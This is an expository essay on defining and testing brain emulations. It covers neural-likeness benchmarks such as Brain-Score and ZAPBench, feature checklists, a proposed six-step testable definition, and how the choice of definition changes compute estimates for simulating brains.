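The best-known collection of such comparisons is Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes its main components. The neural scores measure how well a network predicts recordings from four areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) along the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. A behavioural score measures how closely the network's answers match people's on object-recognition tasks. The overall score averages the two kinds, so a network can offset low neural scores with a high behavioural score.

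Feather and colleagues report that on common benchmarks for macaque IT, vision models predict neural activity about 90% as well as one animal's activity predicts another's. They do nearly as well in mouse visual cortex. But the IT result covers only roughly the first 200 milliseconds after an image appears, a small part of what a visual system does. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, even the best models predict activity far less well than another animal's activity does. Models of hearing also fall short when researchers compare them with human scans by RSA, and no current model comes close to matching a whole brain.

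Networks that perform better on tasks no longer reliably get higher neural scores. Drew Linsley and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks are becoming worse models of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex as they get better at recognising objects. If they are right, a neural score can exclude highly capable networks, which a useful brain-likeness requirement must be able to do.

### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain activity

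Regression and RSA compare responses to stimuli, but a simulation also has to produce later activity from earlier activity. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests this using one larval zebrafish. The team recorded 71,721 of its neurons for about two hours, scanning the brain every 0.9 seconds. The fish saw nine kinds of scene in virtual reality, including one in which swimming did not move it forward, as in the experiments on astrocytes and passivity.

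A model receives either 4 or 256 scans and must predict the next 32, or about half a minute of activity. Its error h steps ahead is the average size of its mistakes over N neurons and T starting times:

E(h) = (1/TN) Σ_t Σ_n |predicted activity of n at t + h − recorded activity of n at t + h|

Activity here is a neuron's change in brightness relative to its own baseline. Most models beat a simple forecast that repeats each neuron's recent average. A stronger forecast uses each neuron's average response to the same stimulus earlier in the session. When predicting 32 steps ahead from 4 scans, only 53 of 120 runs beat this stronger forecast.

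The best model for short inputs was a U-Net, an image-processing network that forecasts the three-dimensional video directly. Its error one step ahead was 0.0182, or just under 2% of baseline brightness. *Aster* (2026) describes an automated research program that found another model with the same error, using 190 times less computing power. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a different automated search, which produced a model that beat all the earlier ones except at one step ahead. *Aster* reports a one-step error of 0.0176 for that system. The computing power needed to reach a given error is therefore not fixed.

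It is hard to tell how good an error of 0.0176 is, because brains are partly random and nobody knows the smallest error a perfect model would make. The NeuroAI Turing Test can't supply a standard either, because the dataset contains only one fish.

Low error is also poor evidence of brain-like wiring. One of the models, Time-Mix, predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past activity, so no neuron in it can influence another. Given 256 scans, it did about as well as the U-Net. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the forecasting models use too little information from other neurons. They are mapping the same fish's connectome, which will let researchers test whether adding the real wiring improves the forecasts.

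The error measure can favour unrealistic activity too. If a neuron's activity is 1 in a random tenth of the scans and 0 in the rest, a model that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.1. A model that predicts 1 equally often but at unrelated times has an average error of 0.18, although its activity looks much more like the neuron's. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest adding measures of whether activity has realistic statistics, such as its typical rhythms. Even those couldn't test the timing of individual spikes, because zebrafish neurons can fire about a hundred times faster than the microscope scanned the brain.

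### Unlike networks with similar scores

Networks with little in common can get nearly the same score. The best models in Höfling and colleagues' comparison included V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict missing parts of videos; CLIP, which learned to match images to text; and VGGT, which learned to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. In most brain areas, several networks scored within the margin of error of the best one. When measured by regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every area, but the networks did not reach that level on RSA. The standard was also substantially higher when each person was compared with the average of the other nine people's scans, which reduces noise, instead of with one other person.

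Regression can hide a mismatch because it can rely on the units that help predict a neuron's activity and give the rest no weight. If one unit out of 1,000 behaves exactly like a neuron in V1, the regression can give that unit a weight of 1 and the others 0. The network then gets a perfect score for that neuron even if its other 999 units don't behave like anything in a brain.

Testing untrained networks, which have random weights, shows how much of a likeness score depends on training. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), regression from trained networks gave correlations of 0.180 for the ventral stream, which handles object recognition, 0.179 for the lateral stream and 0.232 for the dorsal stream. Untrained networks scored 0.091, 0.096 and 0.120. So about half of each score required no training, and the trained networks appeared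 to resemble all three streams to a similar degree. A stricter measure, which accounts for how activity divides into separate components, gave 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.047 for the lateral and 0.058 for the dorsal, both close to the scores of an untrained network.

In 2024, Jeffrey Bowers and Gaurav Malhotra raised a related problem with Brain-Score, arguing that networks predict IT largely by processing the backgrounds of images rather than the objects. Feather and colleagues reply that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should too. That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of IT, but not as a measure of how animals recognise objects, which is how people often read it.

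### Stricter mappings and better-chosen stimuli

One remedy is to limit how flexible the mapping can be. Imran Thobani and colleagues propose choosing a mapping by how well it works between animals. It has to be flexible enough to translate one animal's brain activity into another's, and ideally no more flexible than that. An exact mapping between program states and brain states also needs a limit, and this method offers an empirical way to set it.

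Höfling and colleagues kept the usual measures but added a condition. A good model of V1 shouldn't predict higher visual areas equally well, because those areas respond to more complex features. They took one person's activity in an area, measured how well it matched each of 19 visual areas in another person, and treated the resulting list of scores as the area's signature:

signature of area r = [s(r, area 1), s(r, area 2), …, s(r, area 19)]

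These signatures were very consistent from person to person. The researchers then made the same list for each network and correlated it with the brain's. Every network's list matched the brain's less closely than people's lists matched each other. V-JEPA 2, which had the highest overall scores on the ordinary measures, did badly for most areas.

This is good evidence that the ordinary scores had missed real differences. It is less clear that the signatures reflect how the areas compute, because they agreed better than chance with anatomical connections, estimated from scans of 1,065 people, in only six areas.

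Other stimuli can also reveal differences between models that score equally well on ordinary photographs. Jenelle Feather and others have tested networks with metamers, artificial images or sounds made to produce the same response in a network as a natural one. If a person can easily tell the two apart, the network has discarded information that the brain keeps. Researchers have also used models to design images that activate chosen neurons in animals as strongly as possible. A model that succeeds has correctly predicted responses to images unlike those used to fit it, which is harder than predicting responses to more photographs.

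### Silencing and stimulating neurons

Recordings alone may fail to distinguish two circuits. In an animal, neuron A might excite both B and C, while in a model, A might excite B, which then excites C. If the recording is too slow to detect the extra delay, all three neurons rise and fall together in both cases, and the model gets a perfect score for matching the animal's activity. Silencing B reveals the difference, because C keeps responding in the animal but stops in the model.

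A perturbation test applies the same intervention k to the animal and the model, and compares the changes that follow:

activity with k − activity without k

Perturbation tests check whether a model gets unrecorded transitions right, as Chalmers requires. Models built from wiring have had mixed results. The whole-brain fly model correctly predicted most effects of activating particular cell types, but the simulation based on the worm's connectome did badly when researchers stimulated neurons one at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks with a brain-like spatial layout can predict how interfering with the inferior temporal cortex (IT) changes a monkey's behaviour.

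Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to measure an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others, and to test emulations against it. They argue that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters.

Perturbation tests only work if the modeller can say which part of the model corresponds to the part of the brain being disturbed. A U-Net that forecasts video has no unit corresponding to neuron B, so the modeller cannot silence that neuron in the model. A definition that requires a match under single-neuron perturbations therefore implicitly requires the model to have parts that correspond to single neurons. Perturbing larger regions would require less detailed correspondence but would miss errors within each region.

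### Behaviour and batteries of tests

If two systems behave differently, they must differ inside or have received different inputs. Matching behaviour doesn't prove that their insides match. The digital sphinx, for example, walks realistically with the wrong connectome. Any test also covers only some of the situations a system could meet, and the diary-trained language model may fail only on questions that the diary doesn't answer.

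For whole-brain emulations, Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a battery that tests both activity and behaviour. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, and their paper takes for granted that such emulations will one day exist. The tests of activity would compare:

- how often neurons fire, and how the intervals between their spikes vary
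- how strongly the activity of different neurons is correlated, over short and long periods
- whether particular patterns of spikes recur, and how far neurons fire in synchrony
- how the network responds to stimuli and behaves without them

Some of these would expose faults in the simulation method, such as the false synchrony that overly long time steps can cause, as well as faults in the biology.

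The behavioural part would use standard psychological tests. The N-back task tests working memory by having a person watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. The Stroop test measures control of attention by having them name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Other tests would cover language, movement, planning, social understanding and memories that only the original person has.

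The battery measures how closely an emulation matches the original person. An emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too, so reading fluently would make it a worse match. A test of task performance would not measure this, and a superhuman system would pass it easily. Linssen and Koene also suggest testing soon after the emulation starts running, since living without a biological body would probably change anyone's personality and goals.

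Linssen and Koene describe even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient. Neuroscientists can't yet read the meaning of most spike patterns, nobody knows which of the tests overlap, and there are no agreed pass marks. Linssen and Koene also expect people to weigh fidelity against cost differently, so one customer might pay for detail that another considers pointless.

The pass mark for the behavioural tests could be based on how much the person's own results vary, just as the NeuroAI Turing Test bases its pass mark on variation between animals. If someone scores 48 and 52 on two attempts at a memory test, an emulation that scores 50 is as close as can be expected, while one that scores 65 is a poor copy. Setting a similar limit for activity would require repeated recordings of that person's neurons, which no current method can make across a whole human brain.

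## Turning a list of features into a testable definition

Anyone designing a test must decide which features it covers before setting pass marks. Zanichelli and colleagues give the fullest published checklist, defining a "minimal brain emulation" as the least a model must contain to count as an emulation. Their checklist covers more than Carlsmith's four features and specifies how closely some features must match the brain's.

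### The minimal brain emulation

The checklist has seven dimensions of biological detail, each with up to four grades. The grades for wiring are random connections, connections that follow simple statistical rules, connections that follow complex rules based on systematic studies or partial maps, and a complete, accurate connectome. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), states the minimum in one sentence, and the last column below follows that statement.

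| Dimension | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Minimum for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | About the whole body | About all the brain's neurons |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Diverse |
| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | None stated |
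| Neuron model | Undefined | Neurons with several compartments | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None stated |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

Wiring is the only dimension on which a model clearly needs the highest grade to qualify. A model with fixed synapses and no dopamine could qualify, even though it could never form a lasting memory.

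The report's table marks the minimum by bolding individual cells. Plain-text copies lose the bold, and the label "minimal brain emulation" then appears beside the bottom row, which contains the highest grades. Anyone who reads that row as the minimum will think that Zanichelli and colleagues require microsecond timing, neurons with several compartments, and connections that grow and disappear, when they require none of these.

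The report and its website also define "whole brain" differently. The report requires at least 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of them across 95% of the brain's volume. In a human brain, 10% of the neurons is 8.6 billion, more than half of the roughly 16 billion in the cortex. A model could leave out half the cortex and still meet the 90% rule. The volume condition prevents this, because the cortex and the fibres beneath it make up most of the brain's volume.

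Max Schons, who led the work on the report, has published two other lists. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a "biologically faithful" emulation also needs multi-compartment neurons, full plasticity, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. The guide's highest grade for timing is a millisecond or less, up to a thousand times coarser than the report's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that no official list exists, and his own includes plasticity, hormones and some non-neuronal cells, but not multi-compartment neurons or a body. Three different lists from one project are good evidence that the choice of features isn't obvious even to specialists.

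### Emulation and faithfulness

The checklist is meant to separate emulations from simulations, which only have to match a system's outputs. The diary-trained language model is a simulation because many different brains could have written the same diary. A million-word diary contains about 10 million bits, at about 10 bits a word. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores 4.7 bits, the writer's brain contains about 50 million times as much. The diary therefore can't determine how the writer would respond to something new.

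Zanichelli and colleagues took the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who also wrote it as equations. Let x be the brain's state, I its input and O its output. At each step,

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. Roughly, it simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and gives outputs that stay within a tolerance of the brain's. It is an emulation if F also becomes identical to the brain's rule f when model states are relabeled one-to-one as brain states.

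This is Beckstead's test with a one-to-one mapping, so the binary counter would still count as an emulation of the two-neuron network.

Sandberg and Bostrom's informal definition is stricter, requiring an emulation to be a one-to-one model with all the relevant properties of the original. They call which properties are relevant "a crucial issue". For example, an emulator can repeat an old computer's calculations without modeling its electronics, but reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed model of the circuits.

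They also concede that a brain probably can't satisfy the strict equations. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state eventually produces completely different activity. They suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, since its activity would resemble what the original brain might have produced.

A model can qualify as an emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues use "faithful" only for how well a model's predictions match the biology, which they measure separately. A fly brain model could have all the required parts, including perfect wiring and the right cell types, but predict almost nothing correctly because every neuron's threshold was set too high for it to fire. The U-Net that forecasts zebrafish activity, by contrast, predicts fairly well but has no neurons or connectome. Schons's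 guide blurs this distinction by calling a model faithful if it contains enough biological parts.

### The success criteria of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's own scale grades mainly what a model achieves. Its lowest levels are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. They regard these as milestones on the way to an emulation. The levels above them are:

- **Functional emulation:** the model produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep.
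- **Species-generic emulation:** it shows the full range of the species' behaviour and can learn as well as a real brain.
- **Individual emulation:** its activity resembles that of one particular brain more than that of any other.

Three further criteria are whether the emulation could take over a person's social role, whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom leave these aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

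A model can do well on the 2025 checklist but badly on the 2008 scale. The whole-brain fly model uses spiking point neurons connected according to measured wiring. It may fall just short of the 2025 minimum because its units differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Adding the missing cell types would probably not make it a functional emulation on the 2008 scale, because it is silent until stimulated and so can't reproduce the activity of a resting or sleeping fly. Without plasticity, it also couldn't be species-generic, since real flies learn.

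The 2025 checklist can be applied to a model as soon as it is built, but it counts parts that may not work. The 2008 criteria test whether the parts work together, but they don't specify which parts a model needs.

### A definition in six steps

A usable definition has to cover both parts and performance. Someone could write one as follows.

1. **State the purpose.** This has to come before any measurements, because otherwise a modeller can choose the purpose that suits the finished model.

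2. **Fix the tasks and the target.** The target is a species, and either a typical member of it or one individual. The definition should list the tasks and say how well the model must do them. It should also give a time limit in simulated time, which is the time that passes inside the model.

3. **Choose the features.** A feature belongs on the list if a model without it would be less useful for the stated purpose.

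4. **Give each feature a measure, a tolerance and a control.** The tolerance is the largest mismatch allowed. The control is a system that clearly lacks the feature. If the control passes, the measure is too loose. In the fly feeding experiment, for example, always predicting that the feeding tube would stay still was right 87% of the time, so a pass mark of 85% would have been worthless.

5. **Say how to combine the results.** The model could have to pass every test, or the scores could be added up. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. According to the summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the twelve simulations it shows do well on connectivity but have had little testing against behaviour. Adding scores hides such gaps. A model with five 3s and five 0s gets the same total as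 one with five 2s and five 1s.

6. **List the exempt operations.** Every simulation does some things that no brain does, such as drawing random numbers and looking up connections in memory. It also has to turn images into input spikes and output spikes into movements. These operations need a limit, because a modeller could hide most of the work in them, as the digital sphinx shows. One safeguard is the shuffling test suggested for Eon's fly. If the model still does the task with shuffled wiring, the exempt operations are doing too much.

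### The four-feature example filled in

Suppose we want to estimate how much computing power it takes to do human tasks using brain-like signals. The target is a typical adult, and the tasks are ones an adult can do at a computer. The model must do them as well as the average person, in about the same simulated time.

| Feature | Measure | Tolerance | Control that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-like units | Share of the brain's neurons that have their own unit, with a leaky voltage and a firing threshold | At least 90% | A network of ReLUs |
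| Brain-like connectome | Difference in connection rates between each pair of cell types | No more than between two healthy brains | The same number of neurons and connections, wired at random |
| Binary spikes | Share of spiking neurons whose units send pulses of one size | At least 90% | A program that calls the binary digits of its numbers "spikes" |
| Brain-like firing rates | Average spikes per second at rest, counting only units that stand for neurons | 0.1 to 10 | A fast-firing network padded with silent units |

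The model must pass every test, but the tests don't apply to input and output conversion, random numbers or memory lookups. The program may run slower than real time, because the computation needed per simulated second can still be calculated.

The connectome tolerance and firing-rate range are the ones suggested earlier. The test for spikes leaves out neurons that signal without spikes, such as photoreceptors. Other choices, such as the 90% thresholds, could easily have been different.

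### Applying it to four systems

The human version of the definition applies to three of the systems below. For the connectome-based fly model, the target is an adult fruit fly and the tasks are what a fly does. The upper limit on firing rate also has to change. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from a fly's oxygen consumption that its neurons can average at most about 4 spikes a second, and probably fewer.

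| System | Tasks | Units | Connectome | Spikes | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Passes many | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Vision network converted to spikes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Connectome-based fly model | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Human-scale spiking simulation | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Depends on tuning |

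A large language model fails on all four features. Its units have no voltage that persists and leaks, its wiring follows an engineer's design, and it exchanges ordinary numbers, so it has no firing rate to measure. The definition therefore excludes systems that, according to Schons, already surpass people in many cognitive tasks. Schons's guide calls language models widely successful brain simulations, but the later essay says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The guide's usage fits this report's definition of simulation, which doesn't depend on architecture.

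The vision network is the converted transformer that sorts photographs in 256 steps using one-bit spikes. Sorting photographs is only one of the things people can do. The network's units represent parts of the original artificial network, so they don't count as neurons, and its wiring doesn't match the brain's. If each step lasts 1 millisecond, a unit like the one in the earlier conversion example fires 300 times a second.

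The fly model has 127,400 units for the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%. Its wiring comes from a real fly, so it easily passes the connectome test. But it reproduces only parts of feeding and grooming, and Schons points out that it doesn't fly, socialise, learn or sing. With no input, its firing rate is zero, which is below the lower limit.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, although MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation therefore fails the connectome test, since two healthy brains are very unlikely to differ that much. It was a test of feasibility and didn't perform the range of tasks that a person can. Passing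 the firing-rate test would mean little, because the simulation's average firing rate is easy to adjust.

No system passes every test. If three passes out of five were enough, the fly model would pass. So would the human-scale simulation, once someone had tuned its firing rate, even though its wiring is wrong and it does almost none of the required tasks.

### What changes when one tolerance changes

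Small changes to the definition reverse several of these verdicts:

- **Share of neurons.** If the threshold rises from 90% to the website's 95%, the fly model fails on units. However, Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a count of about 130,000 neurons in the fly's brain. The model includes 98% of that number and would pass either way.
- **Lowest firing rate.** If the definition sets only an upper limit, the fly model passes on firing rates. This would also let in any model that is silent at rest, so it would no longer test whether the model has realistic resting activity.
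- **Connection rates.** If a tenfold error is acceptable, the human-scale simulation may pass on its connectome. A randomly wired control might then pass too, in which case the test would no longer measure anything useful.
- **Length of a time step.** If each step of the vision network represents 100 milliseconds, the unit that fired 300 times a second fires only three times a second and is within the limits. But 256 steps then last 25.6 seconds of simulated time, and a person can recognise a photograph in well under a second. The time limit on the task catches the trick.
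- **Range of tasks.** If the fly model only has to feed and groom, it arguably passes on tasks.

If the definition used the narrower tasks and set no lower limit on firing rates, the fly model would pass all of it. One reporter could then truthfully write a headline calling it a brain-like model of a fly, and another could deny it using the original limits, even though both accepted the same measurements.

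The language model's overall verdict is much more stable. The model lacks the required parts altogether, so no reasonable change to one tolerance would make it pass. Borderline verdicts are less reliable, so anyone who publishes a verdict should also report which changes would reverse it.

### Whether the purpose can justify the list

The six steps make a definition testable, but they alone don't answer Carlsmith's question, "why these and not others?" The natural answer is that the purpose determines the features. Sandberg and Bostrom take this view, writing that the level of detail depends on the chosen success criterion. At their workshop, John Fiala thought that an emulation would need at least a spiking network to capture what is specific to one person's brain, while others thought it would also need ion channels and membrane states. A model of a typical brain might not need these details.

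A simulation for testing drugs needs very different features from those on the four-feature list. A model with perfect wiring and realistic spikes but no adenosine receptors couldn't predict that caffeine makes zebrafish less passive. The model must include these receptors, but it has to match the brain's average firing rate only if that rate affects the drug's action.

"Drug testing" is still too vague. Schons doesn't expect emulations to replace physical experiments with drugs, but thinks they could help researchers choose which neurons or brain areas to target. Someone who only wants to know what happens when an area becomes less active may need a model with good wiring but no receptors. Each use needs its own list of features, so step one has to be naming the decision that the model will inform.

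The four features are harder to justify for forecasting, because someone who only wants to know when computers will match human abilities doesn't need any of them. A forecaster might still study a brain-like model as evidence of how much computing power is enough to match those abilities. The four features suit that use well because they supply the numbers of synapses and spikes that Carlsmith used in his report, now on Coefficient Giving's website.

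That explains why someone would choose these features, but it is a weak justification because it rests partly on how easy they are to count. If chemical signals or learning turn out to need far more computation, an estimate based on this list will be precise but too low.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines another hope, that emulations could multiply the work of trusted people while advanced AI is being developed. Such an emulation would have to keep the judgement and values that made people trust the original, not just work like a typical brain, so it would need to meet something like the individual criterion of 2008. Matching average firing rates would not be evidence that it met that criterion.

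Basic research can call for almost unlimited detail, because a goal as broad as understanding the brain rules out very few features. Anton Arkhipov, who accepts point neurons as a minimum for emulation, told the Allen Institute that his long-term goal is whole-brain models "using all the biological details our Institute is uncovering". These positions are compatible, because the minimum for calling a model an "emulation" can be much lower than what a researcher hopes to build.

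Stating a purpose therefore only partly answers the objection. It gives a reason to include receptors in one model and leave them out of another, and researchers can check that reason with the removal test. For many features, nobody has run that test. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* still lists among the critical unknowns which structures are essential and which are merely nice to have. Even complete data might support more than one list. Tolerances also depend on how serious an error would be, which is a judgement about the model's use.

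The reply also means giving up the idea that one list could define *the* computing power of the brain. That fits Rosa Cao's doubts that any one description is privileged, which she also expressed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019). A drug developer and a forecaster can use different definitions and get very different figures that are both correct.

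## How the definition changes compute estimates and AI forecasts

The computing power needed to simulate a whole human brain depends on how many requirements the definition contains. The table below starts with a minimal model and adds one requirement per row. It uses 1e11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, for a total of 1e14 synapses, and an average of one spike per neuron per second. That gives 1e14 synaptic events per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range. When a row replaces a simple version of a process with a more detailed one, the total no longer includes the computation for the simple version.

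| Requirement added | Multiplication | Running total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A connection for every synapse, which passes on every spike | 1e14 synapses × 1 spike/s × 1 FLOP = 1e14 | 1e14 |
| A unit with a leaky voltage and a threshold for every neuron | 1e11 neurons × 5,000 FLOP/s = 5e14 | 6e14 |
| The brain's own wiring | No extra arithmetic, but about 460 terabytes of memory | 6e14 |
| Synaptic responses that sometimes fail and take time to fade | 1e14 events/s × 40 FLOPs = 4e15 (replaces 1e14) | 4.5e15 |
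| Learning, on a generous budget | 1e14 events/s × 100 FLOPs = 1e16 | 1.5e16 |
| 100 chemical signals at every neuron | 1e11 neurons × 100 signals × 10 updates/s = 1e14 | 1.5e16 |
| Ion channels | 1e11 neurons × 1e6 FLOP/s = 1e17 (replaces 5e14) | 1.1e17 |
| Synapses that change between spikes | 1e14 synapses × 1,000 updates/s × 1 FLOP = 1e17 | 2.1e17 |
| Dendrites modelled piece by piece | 1e11 neurons × 1e13 FLOP/s = 1e24 (replaces 1e17) | 1e24 |

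A model with neuron-like units, a brain-like connectome, binary spikes and realistic firing rates needs only the computation in the first three rows, or about 6e14 FLOP/s. Most of that is used to update the neurons' voltages, whether or not the neurons are firing. If the average firing rate is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 spikes a second, and the brain may have ten times as many synapses, the total is between about 5e14 and 1e16 FLOP/s.

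No step before the last row multiplies the total by more than eight, but modelling the dendrites piece by piece multiplies it by nearly five million. That row requires the neuron model to take a certain form. If units only have to respond as neurons with dendrites do, a simulation could use the ELM neuron, which imitated a detailed model of a rat cell with about 1e7 FLOP/s. At that rate, 1e11 neurons need 1e18 FLOP/s, a millionth of the last row's total. Using the larger network that first imitated the same cell would bring the total to 2e21 FLOP/s.

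The table has no row for doing the brain's tasks using whatever method works. A program that does this doesn't need simulated neurons or synapses, so we can't estimate its computing needs by multiplying the number of neurons or synapses in the brain.

### The levels of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for a series of levels, each more detailed than the last. Four of them show the spread:

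| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 1e18 |
| The chemistry of metabolism in each part of each cell | 1e25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

Zanichelli and colleagues cite the 2008 figures as a range from 1e15 to 1e30, which leaves out the level of single molecules. Even this narrower range spans a factor of a million billion. They say hardware requirements are still "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

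The figure for a spiking network is more than a thousand times the 6e14 FLOP/s in the table above, although both are for spiking neurons with a connection for every synapse. Different synapse counts could explain part of the gap, but even with 1e15 synapses and one spike a second, a program that uses one FLOP per synaptic event needs only 1e15 FLOP/s for those events. It would reach 1e18 only if it updated every synapse every millisecond or used 1,000 FLOPs per event. The difference between the two lowest levels may therefore reflect how the program schedules its updates as much as how closely it matches the biology.

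Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 includes the figure for groups of neurons and ends just below the figure for a spiking network. He was estimating how much computing power is enough to perform the brain's tasks, so he could leave out any detail that doesn't affect those tasks.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith attached probabilities only to his looser kind of brain-like model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. These must also play roughly the originals' part in performing tasks, which stops another part of the model from doing all the work. Without it, someone could attach a language model to 86 billion idle units and call the result brain-like. The conditions also rule out replacing a group of neurons with its average. His probabilities for the minimum that such a model needs are:

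| FLOP/s | Probability | What would put the answer there |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | about 15% | Fewer synaptic events than he estimates, or less than one FLOP for each |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% | Simple spiking units, and little extra computation for learning or dendrites |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% | Up to 100 times more, to cover learning and more complex neurons |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% | Synapses that need constant updates, or neurons as complex as large artificial networks |
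| Above 1e21 | about 5% | A mistake in the arguments from physics, or processes that are very hard to copy with arithmetic |

These add up to a 45% chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough and a 75% chance that 1e17 is. If the probability is spread evenly on a log scale within each range, the median is about 2e15, which fits his description of it as around 1e15.

He also claims, with slightly more confidence, that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, if the model doesn't have to be brain-like. This claim is easy to confuse with the first because the numbers are the same. It should be the more confident of the two, because a model that may use any method can't need more compute than a brain-like model that does the same tasks.

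Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the exact probabilities, which kept shifting even in the last stages of his work. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him were more open than most to low figures. He assumes hardware that can skip silent synapses without overhead, which today's processors do badly.

His summary chart compares the results of several methods with the speeds of real computers. The range of 1e13 to 1e17 comes from adding up the computing power needed for each of the brain's mechanisms, as in the table at the start of this section. Another method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computing power they use to the whole brain. He gives this method less weight because existing programs may not do everything that part does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

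A further method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin this is about 3e-21 joules. If the brain uses 20 watts, then

20 / 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits erased per second

is the most it could manage. To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, one has to assume that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce each operation. Two physicists Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, expected both to be roughly true. Christiano was less sure about the first, because computation that erases nothing is possible in principle and evolution might have found a way to use it.

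If the limit holds, matching the brain's performance can't require the 1e24 FLOP/s in the table's last row, let alone a simulation of the brain's molecules. This is a strong reason not to quote the figures for such models as the brain's computing power.

### The one-FLOP-per-FLOP test

Christiano suggested testing any definition that claims to measure the brain's own capacity by applying it to a computer chip. The definition should give the number of FLOP/s that the chip actually performs, which is 1e14 for the V100 graphics processor. Carlsmith calls this criterion "One-FLOP-per-FLOP".

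The error in a compute estimate depends on which parts of the chip the definition requires a simulation to copy. A circuit for multiplying two 32-bit numbers contains more than 20,000 transistors. A simulation that spends one operation on each transistor every time the circuit is used needs over 20,000 operations to reproduce a single FLOP. This method would put the V100's performance at more than 2e18 FLOP/s, over 20,000 times the actual figure. Simulating logic gates of four transistors each would still give an estimate of 5e17 FLOP/s.

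Requiring a simulation to match only the chip's general layout can give a compute estimate that is too low. Suppose a V100 is running a badly written program in which half the arithmetic has no effect on the result. A simulation with the same layout could skip that half and use only 5e13 FLOP/s.

The totals in the table at the start of this section all count synaptic events, which is roughly like rating a chip's speed by counting how often its transistors switch. An estimate of the brain's computing speed based on these totals could be thousands of times too high or too low.

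Carlsmith's measure based on what an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get a machine to do passes the test for a V100, because the best programmer could get 1e14 FLOP/s out of it and no one could get more. For a brain, the result depends on what counts as programming. If the programmer may only talk to a person and give them things to read, the brain's own ways of learning limit what it can do. A well-trained person might multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper in a few minutes. If the programmer may set every synapse directly, they could turn much of the cortex into a calculator that does the same multiplication far faster, but they would then have built a different machine. Carlsmith thinks someone could draw a reasonable line between programming and rebuilding, though he hasn't tried.

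### Two figures for the same mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for two kinds of emulation. The simpler kind has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more complex kind has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken or strengthen over short periods. Both omit long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia, so neither could form lasting memories. The team doesn't regard the complex version as an upper limit, since a detailed neuron model may have hundreds of compartments.

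Published estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a mouse brain differ by a factor of 50 to 100. A caption in the report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (1e14 FLOP/s), while Zanichelli and colleagues' website gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s. Both list a memory requirement of 1 to 2 terabytes.

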